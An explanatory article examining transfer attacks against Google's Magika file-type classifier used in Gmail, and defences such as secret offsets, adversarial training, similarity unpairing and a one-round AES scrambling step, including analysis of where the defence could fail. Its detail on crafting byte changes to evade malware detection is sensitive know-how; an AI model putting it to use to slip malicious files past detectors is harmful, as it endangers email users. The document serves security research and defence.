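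The attacker can also narrow down the offsets by sending test files to the private model and seeing how it classifies them. Nasr and colleagues then trained new substitutes using the likely offsets. Reaching a given success rate this way took less computation than guessing the offsets at random, but still more than attacking a model with ordinary offsets.

### Adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues also trained a private model on files altered to fool the public one, with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes changed per file. The private model became more robust against changes of that size, but the attack's success rate approached 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

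Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with ten-byte training, and to below 90% with fifteen. Even the smaller loss could mean billions more errors a week, since Google reports on *Magika*'s project page that the tool processes hundreds of billions of files in that time. An attacker could also train substitutes in the same way, which is another reason Nasr and colleagues did not pursue this defence.

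### Making the public model less useful

A company that publishes a small version of a private model can also change the public version. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) studies companies that keep a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones. The two models often share training data or even weights, so the phone version makes a good source model for attacks on the server model.

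They tested 19 such pairs of image classifiers, using noise of at most 8 levels. To measure transfer, they divided the accuracy the server model lost to noise made on the phone model by the accuracy it lost to noise made on the server model itself. If the server model's accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with the phone model's noise and to 5% with its own, this relative fooling rate would be 45/90, or 50%. In the worst cases the rate reached 100%. Attackers who could query the server needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries if they also had the phone model.

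The defence, called similarity unpairing, fine-tunes the public model so that its gradients differ from those of the private one. In the version Nasr and colleagues used for Magika, the public model minimises

$$L\big(f_{\text{public}}(x),y\big)+\lambda\cos\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{public}},\nabla_x L_{\text{private}}\big)$$

The first term keeps the public model accurate. The second penalises it when its gradient for a file points in a similar direction to the private model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

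On the image classifiers, Hong and colleagues reported that unpairing reduced transfer by 50% to 80% and forced attackers to make 2 to 10 times as many queries. (Their abstract gives higher figures, of up to 90% and 10 to 100 times.) The defence aims only to ensure that publishing the phone model doesn't make attacks on the server model easier, not to make the server model robust. By that standard, a phone model trained separately on different data with a different architecture would be a perfect defence, because an attacker could have trained such a model without the company's help.

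This also explains why unpairing was not enough for Gmail. Unpairing makes the downloaded model a worse source for attacks, but an attacker with suitable data and the training code can train other source models. Fine-tuning Magika for ten passes with a penalty reduced transfer from the public model and hardly affected accuracy. Nasr and colleagues then had the attacker fine-tune more substitutes with the same kind of penalty. With more substitutes, the attacker had to change far fewer bytes to succeed 90% of the time.

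### One round of a cipher

The defence that Google adopted combines secret preprocessing with the idea of making models' gradients differ. Before a file reaches the private model, a modified form of the AES cipher scrambles the selected bytes using a secret key. Nasr and colleagues cite *Sitatapatra* as an earlier attempt to block transfer with ideas from cryptography, but that method puts the key inside the network. Google's defence instead trains an ordinary network on the scrambled bytes.

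AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. It arranges each block in a grid of four rows and four columns. As the textbook chapter *AES Design and Implementation (SageMath)* explains, the common 128-bit version has ten rounds, and every round except the last has four steps:

1. A fixed table replaces each byte with another.
2. Each row shifts sideways by a different amount, which moves bytes between columns.
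3. A mixing step combines the four bytes in each column, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones.
4. The cipher combines each byte with a byte derived from the key.

Standard AES also combines the block with part of the key before the first round. The table in step 1 then acts on values the attacker doesn't know, so the same change to a file produces different changes under different keys.

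Suppose someone changes one byte of a file. After step 1, only that byte's replacement is different. Step 2 moves it, and step 3 spreads the change to all four bytes in its column. In a second round, step 2 moves those four bytes into four different columns, and step 3 spreads the change to the whole block.

The last round of standard AES leaves out the mixing step. Nasr and colleagues use a single round, and their description leaves open whether it counts as a last round or an ordinary one. The difference matters:

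| Number of rounds | Bytes changed if every round mixes | Bytes changed if the last round does not mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | almost always 16 | 16 |

Without mixing, a single round only replaces each byte and moves it to a fixed place, much like the older block-wise schemes for images. Nasr and colleagues credit the defence's success partly to diffusion, the spreading of small changes that happens in a cipher. This suggests that their round does mix.

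#### Why more rounds destroy accuracy

A classifier relies on patterns in its input, and a good cipher hides them by making its output look random. One round of the cipher leaves some patterns intact. Suppose the first 16 bytes of two PDF files differ only in the version number, with "%PDF-1.5" in one and "%PDF-1.7" in the other. After one round with mixing, these blocks still share 12 bytes, so a network can learn that both files are PDFs. After two rounds with mixing, they share none, and the network would have to learn each version of the block separately.

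Text is harder still, because the same word can start at any of 16 positions in a block, and each position gives a different scrambled pattern. A convolutional network therefore loses much of its ability to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. With more rounds, any variation elsewhere in the block also changes the whole pattern.

Nasr and colleagues report that one round of scrambling had little effect on accuracy, while more rounds lowered it substantially. They scrambled each block separately, so identical blocks stayed identical. They also tried feeding each scrambled block into the scrambling of the next, as encryption software often does. This lowered accuracy a good deal, presumably because a difference at the start of a file can then affect everything after it.

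The extra computation is negligible. One round adds less than a microsecond per file, and three rounds add well under a millisecond, while Google says Magika takes about five milliseconds to identify a file.

### The attack with 512 substitutes

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute models. Each used one round of the cipher with its own key and seed, and was trained on a different sample of similar files. The attacker searched for changes that fooled all 512 at once, then tried them on a model with a key that none of the substitutes had used.

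With the defence in place, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed about 20% of the time. Without it, changing five bytes was enough to succeed 90% of the time. If the 20% figure comes from all 1,130 files, its sampling error is about two percentage points, though this doesn't account for differences between secret keys.

The result is much stronger evidence than the early tests of keyed image classifiers, whose designers often guessed a few keys or relied on attacks that transfer poorly. Here the attacker trained a complete model for every sampled key and optimised against all of them together. The same approach had defeated secret offsets, probably because two sets of offsets usually select many of the same bytes and leave their values unchanged, whereas two cipher keys can turn the same changed byte into unrelated values. There is then little reason to expect models with different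 keys to react to it in the same way.

Some noise can still work under every key. The cipher hides what a changed byte turns into, but the byte still changes, so if the change destroys a pattern the model relied on, the model loses that evidence under any key. With mixing, 50 changed bytes can alter as many as 200 of the 1,536 bytes the model receives, or 13%, and that much damage could cause errors without optimisation. Nasr and colleagues also found that changing enough bytes at random defeats the defence, and suggest that some of the attack's successes were ordinary classification errors of this kind.

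The attack should therefore be compared with random changes of the same size. If changing 50 random bytes also fooled the model 20% of the time, then training 512 substitutes would have gained the attacker nothing. If random changes rarely worked at that size, the 20% success rate would reflect real transfer between keys, and training more substitutes might raise it.

The result also calls for caution because the test used only 512 substitute models, while the attack on secret offsets used up to eight times as many. If the key-specific part of each model's gradient were 50 times as long as the part all the models share, then by the earlier calculation for averaged gradients, 512 models would achieve about 41% of the greatest possible effect on a new model, and 4,096 about 79%. Nobody has measured this ratio for the cipher, so it is hard to tell whether 512 models came close to the limit.

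Noise made on an unrelated hardened network did far more damage to LINAC than noise made on networks with other keys, so the kind of substitute matters too. Nasr and colleagues accept that noise from unrelated models might also transfer to theirs. They conclude that someone with the public version gains no advantage against a private model defended this way. The attack with 512 keyed substitutes supports that conclusion, but noise made on ordinary and hardened models without the cipher would test it more directly.

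### Attackers the defence does not stop

The attacker in this test had neither the private model's weights nor its key, so the result doesn't show whether a key protects a model whose weights have leaked. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with full access could still succeed, but they did not test one with the weights but not the key. Rusu and colleagues broke block-wise shuffling under those conditions, and a small nonlinear approximation of one round of the cipher might be enough to break this defense too.

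Cryptographers trust AES with all its rounds. Gmail's defence uses only one, which is far weaker, so the cipher's reputation doesn't show that the defence is secure. One round works here partly because outsiders can't see the scrambled bytes or the model's weights.

Google also has an easier job than a manufacturer of cameras or cars. It can keep the key and the weights on its servers, so an attacker can't find them by taking a device apart. It needs to train only one keyed model at a time.

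If all Gmail accounts use the same keyed model, however, a file that fools it for one recipient should fool it for the others too, so the attacker doesn't need noise that transfers between keys. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the private model directly works better than transferring noise from substitutes, and that an attacker with enough queries can bypass the defence. Gmail can make such queries difficult by limiting or blocking suspicious senders, and other checks hide some of what Magika decides.

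*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* appeared at a major computer security conference in 2025, after Google had deployed the defence. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack on the defence or applied it to another task. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a newer public model that recognises more than 200 file types, so the success rates measured on 113 types may not apply exactly to current models.

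Nasr and colleagues doubt that the method would work as well on harder tasks. They think it succeeds on file types because the types differ so clearly that a network can still tell them apart after some scrambling. Files of one type often share identical sequences of bytes, such as a standard header, and a fixed key always scrambles a given block the same way.

Blocks of pixels rarely repeat so exactly in photographs. Two pictures of the same cat differ slightly at almost every pixel, and a cipher turns slight differences into large ones. AprilPyone and Kiya's lookup table for images reduced accuracy only slightly, but it replaced only half the values in each block and did not mix them. If a full round with mixing scrambled every block of a photograph, almost every scrambled block would be new to the network, leaving few repeated patterns to learn from.
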